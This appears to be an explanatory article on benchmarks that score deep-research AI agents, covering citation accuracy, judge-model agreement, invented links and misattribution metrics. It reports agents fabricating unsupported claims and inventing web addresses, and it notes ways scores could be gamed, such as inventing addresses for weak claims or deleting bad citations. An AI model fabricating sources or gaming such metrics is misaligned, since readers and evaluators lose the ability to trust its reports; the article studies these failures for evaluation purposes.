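# Benchmarks for deep-research agents: measuring citations, plans, summaries and open-ended report quality

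## How deep-research agents work and how they are tested

A deep-research agent is a language-model system that plans its research, searches and reads the web over many steps, and then writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one. People use them for market analyses, literature reviews and comparisons of options, which would otherwise take hours. These are open-ended tasks, meaning that many different reports can satisfy the same request and there is no answer key to grade them against.

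That makes the agents hard to test. Researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Different benchmarks test whether the citations support the text, whether the agent planned sensible searches, what it kept from the pages it read, and how good the report is as a whole. Other language models do most of the grading, and they also make mistakes.

### From a request to a report

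In one of the 100 tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the user wants a "market size analysis report" on Japan's elderly population. The report should estimate how many elderly people Japan will have between 2020 and 2050 and how much they might spend on clothing, food, housing and transport, based on population projections, older people's willingness to spend, and likely changes in their habits.

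*Deep Research*, a survey of these systems (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into four stages: planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. A plan is a sequence of subgoals, P = [s₁, s₂, …, sₙ]. For each subgoal, the agent writes a set of search queries based on the plan, the subgoal and the evidence gathered so far, so what it reads affects what it searches for next.

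*Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang et al., 2026) describes a system from Salesforce and prints the outline it drew up for the Japan task. The outline's three main questions are how the elderly population will change, how large each market is, and how spending behavior will shift. It also has dozens of smaller questions under these, such as the number of people over 65 in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050, or the split between the 65–74, 75–84 and over-85 groups. The system writes the outline before it runs any searches because, its designers say, early results pull an agent toward whatever is easy to find. A second pass then looks for missing or vague questions.

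Next, the agent has to turn the plan into searches. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2026 paper on agents that rate their own confidence, follows the same task through this step. The agent first planned four general web searches, covering population projections, spending by category, consumer behavior and overall market size. It rated its confidence in this plan at 0.88, below the required 0.95, and listed problems, including that the searches were too vague about official data sources and about how to combine spending with population. After several rounds of revision, it had nine searches. One targeted projections from the United Nations and from IPSS, Japan's national population institute. Another looked for spending per person, since a market's size is roughly the number of people multiplied by what each one spends. Clothing, food, housing and transport each got a search. The revised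 plan looks better, but the final confidence of 0.96 is the model's own rating, not evidence that the report improved.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces searching to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a short snippet. A fetch returns the text of one page. At every step the agent looks at its history and picks the next action. The full record, including plans, searches, page visits and notes, is called the agent's trajectory. Trajectories can be long, and one open model, MiroThinker-30B, averaged between 42 and 62 steps per task on four sets of search questions.

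No agent can easily keep every page in its context for that long, so it has to condense what it reads. In Choubey and colleagues' system, a separate agent handles each step of the plan and returns a structured summary of its findings. Later steps receive only the summaries that the plan says they need. This keeps the working text short, but a figure missing from a summary is unavailable to every step that relies on that summary.

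Each of those agents decides what information would be enough before it starts, then searches until it has found that information. After each batch of steps, the system compares its findings with the outline and can add new steps. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, then completes the remaining steps and turns the collected material into a report.

Deep-research agents can produce very different reports for the same task. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two reports on Japan's elderly consumers over the same thirty years. One estimates total demand under three scenarios and finds that demand could hold steady if higher spending per person offsets a smaller elderly population. The other divides the market into groups, distinguishing people living alone who may need home care and deliveries from active retirees who may prefer travel. Both reports address the task,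 and a business might reasonably want either.

### Deep search and deep research

Agents also use the same search-and-fetch loop for what researchers call deep search, where they have to find one hidden fact. Yu and colleagues write that the difficulty in deep search is locating sparse evidence and knowing when to stop, while in deep research it is reconciling many sources and organizing them into a consistent report.

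GAIA and BrowseComp are the best-known deep-search tests. *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes GAIA as 466 real-world questions that have unambiguous answers and require some mix of browsing, reasoning, file handling and calculation. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find by typing the question into a search engine. Its writers wanted questions that are hard to solve but easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that they also confirmed that the models of the time, including an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, could not answer them. An agent's score is the share of its answers that match the key.

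To make such a key possible, the question writers have to exclude many kinds of questions. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test of the same type, excludes any question that has more than one plausible answer or whose answer changes over time. The Japan task breaks both rules, because it has many acceptable answers and rests on projections that new census data will alter.

A high score on deep search is limited evidence that an agent writes good reports, partly because poor research can still produce a right answer. Yu and colleagues had a judge model (GPT-5) read trajectories and label the errors in them. On XBench-DS, another set of search questions, GPT-5-mini answered 41 of 100 correctly, but the judge found only 19 trajectories free of error. At least 22 of the correct answers therefore followed a flawed search, usually one that had stopped too early. The gap was much smaller on BrowseComp,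 where the same model answered 15% of questions correctly and 14% of its trajectories were free of error, so there the answer was a fair guide to the quality of the search.

The more basic problem is that a short answer leaves most of the job untested. Naming the right person or year shows that an agent can find a fact, but it doesn't require the agent to choose between two conflicting population projections, explain the assumptions behind an estimate, or attach the right source to each of eighty sentences. There is a related gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of its combined benchmark index.

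### Why benchmarks split the score

A single grade for the whole report, the obvious alternative to an answer key, can be similar for agents that fail in very different ways. Yu and colleagues also examined two deep-research agents on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. The first, which ran on GPT-5, drifted away from the user's instructions in 51 reports and fabricated claims in 25, meaning that nothing it had retrieved supported them. The second, which ran on a different model, drifted in only 7 reports but fabricated claims in 80. Their overall quality scores were 0.54 and 0.48, so someone choosing between them by score alone could miss how much more often the second fabricated claims.

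A thin report can also have accurate citations. Du and colleagues tested 16 systems in the spring of 2025 and measured citation accuracy, the share of claim-and-source pairs in which the cited page supports the claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest citation accuracy, at 94%, but the lowest score for report quality. It averaged only about 10 supported citations per task, and an agent that says little has few chances to cite wrongly. Google's Gemini Deep Research had the highest quality score and averaged 111 supported citations per task, with a citation accuracy of 81%.

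Two of the main benchmarks, ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II, grade reports against lists of criteria that experts wrote or that come from experts' reports. Wu and colleagues drew some of their tasks from these two sets.

| Benchmark or study | What the agent produces | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, BrowseComp | A short answer | Match with an answer key |
| DeepResearch Bench | A report | Citations; whole-report quality against another report |
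| DeepResearch Bench II, ResearchRubrics | A report | Whole-report quality against a list of criteria |
| CompareDR | A report | Criteria for each report; preferences between pairs of reports |
| Yu and colleagues | A trajectory | Types of error in searching, reading and writing |

The table has no separate column for plans or summaries, and for some time researchers did little to test them separately. Zhang and colleagues complained in 2025 that researchers mostly judged plans by whether the final answer was correct, which makes planning failures hard to diagnose. If the Japan report has no figures for clothing, the agent may never have planned to look for them, or it may have found them and lost them in a summary. The finished report looks the same in both cases, but the two failures need different fixes.

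### DeepResearch Bench

DeepResearch Bench is a useful running example because it scores both citations and overall quality, and many later studies reuse its tasks. It has 100 tasks, 50 in English and 50 in Chinese, across 22 fields.

Du and colleagues wanted the mix of topics to match what people ask. They began with 96,147 anonymized queries from users of a chatbot with web search. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, picked out the 44,019 that needed several rounds of searching, some analysis and a report. The same model sorted these into the 22 fields, and the team divided the benchmark's 100 tasks among the fields in the same proportions. The two largest shares went to science and technology and to business and finance, according to the *DeepResearch Bench* project page.

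People with doctorates and senior practitioners with more than five years of experience in the field proposed the tasks, and the team screened each one for clarity and difficulty. The tasks include the Japan one and another on the incomes and finances of China's nine social strata in 2025, with particular attention to the size and wealth of the middle class. *DRACO* (2026) instead built its tasks from real user requests to Perplexity's research agent, reworded to protect privacy and made harder.

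The expert-written tasks are clear and demanding, but they may be tidier than what an ordinary user types. The 100 tasks are spread over 22 fields, fewer than five per field on average, so a claim that some agent is strong in law or weak in transport is based on only a few reports. Du and colleagues list the small scale among the benchmark's limitations. Expert time limits both how many tasks can be written and how many reports can be graded, since a specialist needs 30 to 60 minutes to read one report properly.

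### Judges and measures of agreement

Because of that cost, most benchmarks use a judge model, a language model that receives the task, the report and grading instructions and returns a mark. The judge may use a rubric, a list of criteria written for the task, often with weights. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a report meets the first and last, it earns 4 out of 6 points. The judge may instead compare the report with another report on the same task, called a reference report.

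Precision and recall measure how well a report's findings match the findings wanted. Suppose an expert lists 20 facts that a good report on Japan's elderly market should contain. A report contains 15 factual statements, and 12 of them match facts on the list. Precision is the share of the report's statements that match the list, 12 of 15, or 80%. Recall is the share of the list that the report contains, 12 of 20, or 60%. A report that makes only a few safe claims can have high precision but low recall, while a sprawling report can have high recall but low precision. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 0.69, and is low if either is low.

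The judge also needs to be checked, normally against people. In a hypothetical test, human readers compare 100 claims with their cited pages and decide that the page supports the claim in 80 cases and fails to in 20. A judge model agrees with them on 76 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, or 86 cases in total. A useless judge that always answers "supported" would agree with them on 80.

| Measure | Judge model | Always "supported" |
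|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 86% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.51 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and humans give the same verdict, here 76 plus 10 out of 100, or 86%. Even the useless judge gets a respectable score on this measure, because most pairs are supported. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's success rates on the pairs humans marked supported and on those they marked unsupported. The judge model gets 95% of the supported pairs right and 50% of the unsupported ones, so its balanced accuracy is 72.5%.

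Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. The humans label 80% of cases "supported" and the judge model labels 86% "supported" (76 correct plus 10 mistaken). If their verdicts were independent, both would choose "supported" in 0.80 × 0.86 = 68.8% of cases and "unsupported" in 0.20 × 0.14 = 2.8%, so they would agree in 71.6%. Kappa is the observed agreement minus this chance agreement, divided by the maximum possible difference, which gives (0.86 − 0.716) ÷ (1 − 0.716), or about 0.51. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

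Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. For "unsupported", the judge model has a precision of 10 out of 14 and a recall of 10 out of 20, which gives an F1 of 0.59. For "supported", the F1 is 0.92. The average is 0.75. The "unsupported" score matters most here because the aim is to find unsupported claims.

Published results often include only some of these measures. Du and colleagues checked their citation judge on 100 pairs and found that it matched humans on 96% of the supported pairs and 92% of the unsupported ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 94%. Kappa depends on how many pairs were of each kind. At those rates, it would be 0.88 with an even split and about 0.67 with 95 supported pairs and 5 unsupported ones.

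Whole reports are harder to agree on than single citations. Wu and colleagues asked people which of two reports was better, with a tie allowed, and their automatic evaluator matched the human choice for 69 of 80 pairs (86.25%). The kappa was 0.746, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 46% agreement. The evaluator's macro F1 was only 64.2% when it had to recognize deliberate changes in quality in 119 revised reports. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, since experts in the study by Du and colleagues agreed with one another 68% of the time when comparing pairs of reports on the same task.

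## Citation accuracy and how it is computed

A citation can fail because the link doesn't open, the page is about something else, or the page is on the right subject but doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Suppose a report on Japan's elderly market gives a figure for the number of people over 65 in 2040 and links to a page from IPSS, Japan's national population research institute. The link might lead to an error message, a page on birth rates, or the right population projection but with a different number. Readers are least likely to notice the last failure, because the link opens an official page on the right topic.

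### How FACT scores a report

DeepResearch Bench grades citations with a procedure called FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness). A judge model first lists every factual statement in the report that has a citation, along with the URL of the cited page. If several statements cite the same page for exactly the same fact, the judge keeps only one, so an agent gains nothing by repeating itself. A web service called Jina Reader then fetches the text of each page, and the judge labels each statement "support" or "not support" based on whether the text gives enough evidence for it.

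Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge throughout. They found it almost as accurate as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and cheaper to run, which matters when a single report can contain more than a hundred claims to check.

Let N be the number of pairs left after the judge removes duplicates, and S the number it marks as supported. For one report:

accuracy = S ÷ N, or 0 if N = 0

A system's citation accuracy is the plain average of this figure over all tasks. Its effective citations are the average over all tasks of S, the number of supported pairs in a report.

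Suppose a report makes 40 claims and cites one page for each of 30 of them. If the judge finds support for 24, citation accuracy is 24 out of 30, or 80%, and the report has 24 effective citations. The ten uncited claims don't affect either number, although some other benchmarks do penalize them. A report with only five safe claims, all cited and supported, scores 100% for citation accuracy.

| Report | Claims | Cited | Supported | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
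|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 40 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 24 |
| Cautious | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| No citations | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Average | | | | 60% | 9.7 |

If one system had written all three reports, its citation accuracy would be 60%. Pooling the pairs would instead give 29 out of 35, or 83%. FACT gives every report the same weight, so five citations in a short report count as much as thirty in a long one, and a report without citations pulls the average down sharply.

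Du and colleagues do not say how FACT counts a page that Jina Reader cannot open. Suppose four of the six unsupported pairs in the long report above have dead links. Citation accuracy is 80% if those four count as unsupported, but 24 out of 26, or 92%, if they are left out. Leaving them out would mean an agent could raise its score by inventing web addresses for its weakest claims.

Metrics with similar names can also test different things. FACT's accuracy is close to citation recall in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which is the fraction of claims that their cited sources support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, includes a "citation precision" test that accepts a source if it supports "some key points" of the statement. If a sentence gives both the size of Japan's elderly population and its monthly spending on housing, a page with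 only the population figure could pass that test but should fail FACT's, which requires sufficient evidence for the statement.

### The first results, from spring 2025

The table compares three of the agents that Du and colleagues tested. Its last column is a rough estimate from the two published figures.

| Agent | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task | Unsupported pairs per task (approx.) |
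|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90% | 31 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81% | 111 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78% | 41 | 12 |

Gemini and OpenAI had similar accuracy, but Gemini's reports contained about twice as many unsupported pairs, along with far more supported ones. Du and colleagues took Perplexity's higher accuracy as a sign that it was better at recalling what its sources said. Perplexity may also have chosen easier claims, and FACT can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

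Citation accuracy also varied widely between products from the same company. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a chat model with web search, scored 79%, while its Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 39%. All of these products have changed since, so the figures are mainly useful as a record of the first large comparison.

### Working links and unsupported claims

FACT combines its checks into one verdict. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, score them separately. The team, from PricewaterhouseCoopers, gave 14 language models the same kind of research agent and drew 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. A fixed program, with no language model involved, finds the citations in each report and matches them to sentences. The system then gives every pair three pass-or-fail marks:

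- Link Works passes if the page opens. Error codes, timeouts and blocked access all count as failures.
- Relevant Content passes if a judge model finds that the page covers the same topic as the claim.
- Fact Check passes if the judge finds the facts, numbers and dates in the claim supported by the page or consistent with it. It fails if the page contradicts them, does not contain them, or leaves the judge uncertain.

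| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models, and every closed model cited pages on the right topic more than 80% of the time. The share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 24% to 77%. A check for dead or off-topic links would have found few problems with GPT-5.4, even though more than half of its citations did not support their claims.

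The three open models often failed to produce a usable report. Pixtral Large produced one with valid citations for only 17% of questions, so its 51% support score is based on very few reports. The other scores may also cover fewer questions than they appear to. All 14 success rates are multiples of one thirtieth (83.3% is 25 out of 30, for example), which fits 30 questions per model much better than 130.

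These support scores are well below the 78% to 90% that FACT gave the main agents a year earlier. The two methods pair sentences with citations differently and may resolve doubtful cases differently, so the lower scores don't show that agents got worse. Neither team scored the same reports with both methods.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on tool calls (searches and page visits) for two of the models. The share of supported claims fell as the limit rose.

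| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The scores for working links and on-topic pages both stayed above 92% at every limit. The team's explanation is information overload, meaning that the more sources a model has to combine, the more often it attributes a fact to the wrong source or blends several sources together.

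A flaw in the scoring method could also make scores fall, but only if it lowers them more for reports that draw on more searching.

One possible cause of the fall is a limit on how much of each page the judge sees. The relevance judge sees only the first 5,000 characters, around 800 words. Onweller and colleagues do not say whether the same limit applies to the support judge. Their pseudocode passes the same stored page text to both checks, but it does not show whether that text has already been cut. If the limit applies to both, a correct figure from page 30 of a government report would count as unsupported. An agent with more tool calls has more chances to use details from deep inside long documents, so more of its correct citations could be marked as unsupported.

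How the program assigns citations could have a similar effect. A citation at the end of a passage also applies to all the uncited sentences before it. If a four-sentence paragraph has one link at the end and the linked page supports only the last sentence, the program makes four pairs, three of which fail, and the score is 25%. If the link applied only to its own sentence, the score would be 100%. The rule is reasonable because writers often mean one citation to cover several sentences, but it penalizes paragraphs that mix several sources or add the agent's own analysis. Reports based on more searching may well have more such paragraphs. Onweller and colleagues do not report how many sentences each citation covered at each limit.

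Counting "uncertain" as a failure makes sense for readers, since a citation that leaves them unsure does not help them verify the claim. But a judge may also be uncertain because a table did not load or the text stops too early, and the published scores do not separate these cases from claims that a page contradicts. The team calibrated the judge using human review of only 50 to 100 of its decisions and did not publish an agreement rate. This does not show whether the judge is equally accurate on simple and complicated sentences.

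The samples may also be small. The tables for this test don't list sample sizes, but the decimals in the scores indicate how small they could be. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two calls could be as few as 11 pairs out of 14, and with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 52% and 92%. The two-call score matters because more than half of GPT-5.4's total decline comes between two and ten calls. Its score falls by only nine points between ten and 100 calls, then by another 20 at 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the scores at 10, 50 and 70 calls could each come from fewer than 50 pairs, so the small differences among its last four results mean little.

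These results also don't match the main test, where GPT-5.4 scored 48%, slightly above its score with a limit of ten calls. Onweller and colleagues report that the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls in the main test. If those are calls per question, GPT-5.4 searched about as much there as in the runs where it scored between 17% and 37%.

Other experiments do suggest that part of the decline is real. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had one small model write 63 briefs with citations to research papers and varied how much of each paper it received. With 1,500 characters per paper instead of 400, the share of cited claims that were supported rose from 45% to 58%. A second judge also found an improvement. An agent that collects many sources may have less room for each one, and might then make claims that go beyond the extract it read. However, Chaganti's model is far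 smaller than GPT-5.4, and the test covered only short extracts.

Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from the output of each component in three open research systems and checked them against the material that component had received. They counted unsupported statements and lost or incomplete citations as mistakes. Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the component that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. The components also differed in other ways, including the models they ran on, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap.

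The evidence makes some decline likely, but its size is much less certain, especially GPT-5.4's fall of 62 points. Onweller and colleagues could test the alternative explanations by rescoring the same reports with the full page text and with each citation tied only to its own sentence.

### Broken links and invented links

A dead link may once have led to a real page that has since moved or disappeared (link rot), or the model may have made up the address. The reader sees the same error in both cases, but fresher search results would help only with link rot.

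Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to separate stale links from hallucinated ones. They requested every link that ten systems had cited in the reports Du and colleagues had collected. They counted any error code, failed connection or timeout as a failure, except for code 403, which sites often use to block automated visitors. They then looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and called the link stale if the archive had a copy from any date and hallucinated if it had none.

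Rao and colleagues report a total of 53,090 links, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the collection, including the 13 they left out of the analysis.

| System | Links tested | Failed, archived copy exists | Failed, no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
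| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Across the ten systems, between 3% and 13% of links failed and had no record in the archive. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research agents invent links more often than chat models with search (10.7% against 4.8%). That comparison depends almost entirely on Gemini, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight chat models. Rao and colleagues suggest that Gemini may create plausible new addresses from patterns in those it has seen, while OpenAI's agent may be limited to pages it has visited. They could not inspect either system.

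They also argue that invented links make support scores such as FACT's too high. That depends on how the score treats pages that do not open. If FACT already marks pairs citing those pages as unsupported, its score accounts for the problem. This could matter a great deal for Gemini's agent, since 18.5% of its links failed in the later test and FACT had marked about 19% of its pairs as unsupported. The failed links and the unsupported pairs may not match, because some links may have broken between the two tests.

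### What a missing archived copy shows

The Wayback Machine does not have a copy of every web page. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) describes a 2007 study by Dimitrova and Bugeja, which found that the archive had only about 53% of the vanished web pages that scholarly works had cited. The archive has grown since, and its coverage of the pages that research agents cite may be better or worse. Either way, the method of Rao and colleagues counts a real page as invented if it disappeared before the archive saved it.

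The evidence of invented links is fairly strong for Gemini's agent but weak for OpenAI's. For OpenAI's agent, 6.6% of links failed but had an archived copy, and 3.5% failed and had none. If the archive holds 65% of vanished pages, link rot alone would explain both figures. At the same coverage, link rot would explain only about 3 percentage points of the 13% of links from Gemini's agent that failed and had no archived copy.

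By contrast, four OpenAI chat models had about 109 failed links in total, and the archive had copies of none of them. If the pages had once existed, the archive should have had at least a few, so Rao and colleagues reasonably suspect that the models invented the links. But a technical fault could produce the same result. For example, if a system added a tracking code to the end of each address, the archive might hold the page only under the address without the code.

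Rao and colleagues call their rates "conservative lower bounds" on the true rates of invention, but their reasons do not establish this. Gaps in the archive push the estimate up, as they acknowledge in the same footnote. They also note that they did not count code 403 as a failure. But when they opened 383 such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live or merely blocked, so leaving them out hid almost no invented links.

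The same audit found errors in the other direction. The team's main test counts a link as failed when a site limits the rate of requests or the connection breaks, but in a browser, 99% of the rate-limited pages and 52% of those with connection errors were not dead. Any such page without an archived copy would count as hallucinated. The effect on the deep-research reports is unknown, because the audit used links from a separate set of expert questions, and most of its rate-limited pages were on Reddit, which the team had corrected for in that set.

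Some errors make invented links look real. A website may show a normal page for any address, including a made-up one, and the archive may have saved such a page. The 3% to 13% range estimates the share of links that failed and had no archived copy. Because there are errors in both directions, the true rate of invented links could be lower or higher.

A later paper, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), suggests how often this kind of test raises a false alarm. It applied a stricter version to ordinary chatbot answers, looking up a page in the archive only if the site explicitly reported that the page did not exist. Its data also showed which links had come from the search engine. In real ChatGPT conversations, 159,580 cited links had appeared in search results, so the model cannot have invented them, but the test still flagged 3,190 (2.0%).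 It flagged only 1.0% of the 8,930 links that had not appeared in the results.

False alarms at that rate could explain much of the 3% that Rao and colleagues found for the Claude models, but not the 13% for Gemini's agent. Amani and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on newer models with 1,000 prompts. The test flagged 1 of 534 links from GPT-5.3-chat, 6 of 4,406 from Grok-4.3 and 121 of 6,790 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 121 of Claude's flagged links had come from its search results, so the 1.8% rate doesn't measure its tendency to make up addresses.

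Because these were short answers with about four to eight links each, they don't show how often a current deep-research agent invents links in a long report. The closest evidence is from Onweller and colleagues, who found one broken link in 2,159 checks for GPT-5.4. Their system fetches the pages in the same run that writes the report, which leaves little time for link rot. Rao and colleagues tested reports written in spring 2025, so the cited pages had more time to disappear.

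### Repairing links

Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a small program that an agent can use to check its own links before it delivers a report. It requests each URL and labels it live, dead with an archived copy, likely hallucinated, or unknown. Unlike the team's main test, urlhealth looks in the archive only when a site returns a 404 (page not found) error. It labels rate limits, blocked pages and connection errors as unknown, which avoids many of the false alarms described above.

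They gave the tool to three models answering 435 expert questions. The models could check their links, replace those that failed, and check again.

| Model | Broken links before | Broken links after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but the figures count only links the tool could confirm as broken. The status of 10% to 20% of links remained unknown. Most of these probably work, since the browser audit found only 11% of a sample of them dead. The same tool guided the repairs and measured the result, so any consistent error it makes would not show up in the final rates.

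A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing URLs that the tool had already flagged. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, 48 likely fabricated URLs remained.

The link-checking tool accepts any page that opens, so a model can replace a broken link with a page that has nothing to do with the claim. Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims. An agent that checks its links would still need to read each new page to confirm that it supports the sentence citing it.

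## Claims without citations, wrongly credited sources and missing sources

Citation accuracy covers only the claims that have a citation. The long report in the earlier example scored 80%, but its citations supported only 24 of its 40 claims, or 60%. Neither figure shows why the other 16 claims were unsupported, or whether the agent missed an important source.

Suppose someone goes through everything the agent read and sorts the 40 claims like this:

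| Result | Cited claims | Uncited claims |
|---|---|---|
| The cited page supports the claim | 24 | – |
| Only another page the agent read supports it | 4 | 7 |
| Nothing the agent read supports it | 2 | 3 |

Four of the cited claims are misattributions, meaning that evidence for them exists but the report credits the wrong page. Five claims are fabrications, two with a citation and three without. A claim classed as a fabrication can still be true, since the model may have remembered it from training. The seven uncited claims in the middle row are supported by evidence but have no link of their own.

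Source recall measures what share of the sources an expert would have used appears in the report's citations. If a specialist on Japan's elderly market would use 20 sources and the report cites 8 of them, its source recall is 40%, even if every claim in the report is well supported.

### Evidence for uncited claims

Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence, so an uncited claim often rests on a page cited a few lines earlier. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from LG AI Research, includes a checker that looks for those earlier citations. It has 50 tasks in 13 fields, which experts made by turning very hard exam questions into requests for full reports.

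A language model first splits the report into individual claims and decides where the evidence for each one should be. In the team's example, a passage about solar cells, one sentence gives a laboratory efficiency above 45% and cites a source. The next sentence explains the gain by the layering of different materials. It has no citation, but it depends on the first sentence, so the checker tests it against the same source. The checker also uses that source for a sentence in the next paragraph about solar farms needing less land. A claim that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane depends on nothing earlier, so the checker records it as having no source. The checker skips recaps and common knowledge.

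If C(s) is the set of citations attached to sentence s, and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, the sources to check are:

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(k) for every k in R(s)

A claim doesn't pass just because it inherits a citation. A judge model still has to find support for it on the page.

Only 62.5% of the checkable claims in the evaluated reports had their own citation. Han and colleagues estimate that tracing claims back to earlier citations extends the check to about 91%, which is probably optimistic. In their test on 131 claims that the model had correctly classified as depending on an earlier citation, tracing recovered 74% of the citations that experts had linked to those claims. The test excluded claims that the model had wrongly classified as having no source.

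The two DEER scores that matter most here are claim factuality and evidence coverage. Claim factuality is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims with a direct or inherited citation. Despite its name, it measures support, not truth. Evidence coverage is the share of all claims that have such a citation. In the 40-claim report, if the seven uncited claims in the middle row all inherit the right page, claim factuality is 31 out of 37, or 84%, and evidence coverage is 37 out of 40, or 92.5%.

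Claim factuality leaves out claims with no source, so deleting bad citations can raise the score. If the agent deleted the citations from its six badly cited claims, and the checker found no earlier citation for them, claim factuality would rise to 31 out of 31. Evidence coverage would fall to 77.5%, so the two scores need to be read together. Even then, a harmless summary sentence lowers coverage as much as an unsourced statistic does.

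DEER also rates the sources, treating journals, official statistics and established institutions as reliable, and personal blogs, social media and unverified forums as unreliable. Its reliability score is the share of references that are reliable and support a claim, so an official page that doesn't support the claim lowers the score as much as a blog that does.

Another score measures how heavily the report leans on a few sources. If sᵢ is source i's share of the citations and N is the number of sources:

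diversity = 10 × (1 − (Σsᵢ² − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N))

With four sources, an even split of citations scores 10. If one source gets seven of ten citations and the others get one each, the score is 6.4.

To test the support check, two people judged 100 claims and found only five unsupported. The automatic checker was right 77% of the time. With so few unsupported claims, most of its errors must have been supported claims that it rejected, so the claim factuality scores may well be too low. The checker was right 88.5% of the time on an augmented set designed to test whether it could spot unsupported claims.

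For overall report quality, DEER gives its judge models expert guidance, a list of what a good report on the task must contain. For a task on value iteration, a method for solving decision problems, one of the 12 items is a case in which the method fails to converge at the promised rate. Han and colleagues compared five judge models with experts on 45 reports, three for each of 15 tasks.

| Instructions to the judge | Same order for a pair of reports | Correlation with experts |
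|---|---|---|
| Overall quality only | 68% | 0.63 |
| DEER's general criteria | 76% | 0.64 |
| General criteria and expert guidance | 84% | 0.73 |
| Two experts compared with each other | 79% | 0.81 |

The guidance clearly helps, although a correlation over three reports is a rough measure even when averaged over 15 tasks. Each judge was compared with the average of two experts, which is steadier than either expert alone, so the 84% doesn't mean the judges are better than experts.

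### Wrong source or no source?

Telling a misattribution from a fabrication requires checking each claim against pages it doesn't cite. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, do this with two tables of zeros and ones. Each row is a statement and each column is a source listed with the answer. The citation matrix C has a 1 wherever the statement cites the source. The support matrix F has a 1 wherever the source supports the statement, cited or not. Multiplying them cell by cell (⊙) leaves only the correct citations:

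citation accuracy = Σ(C ⊙ F) ÷ ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C ⊙ F) ÷ ΣF

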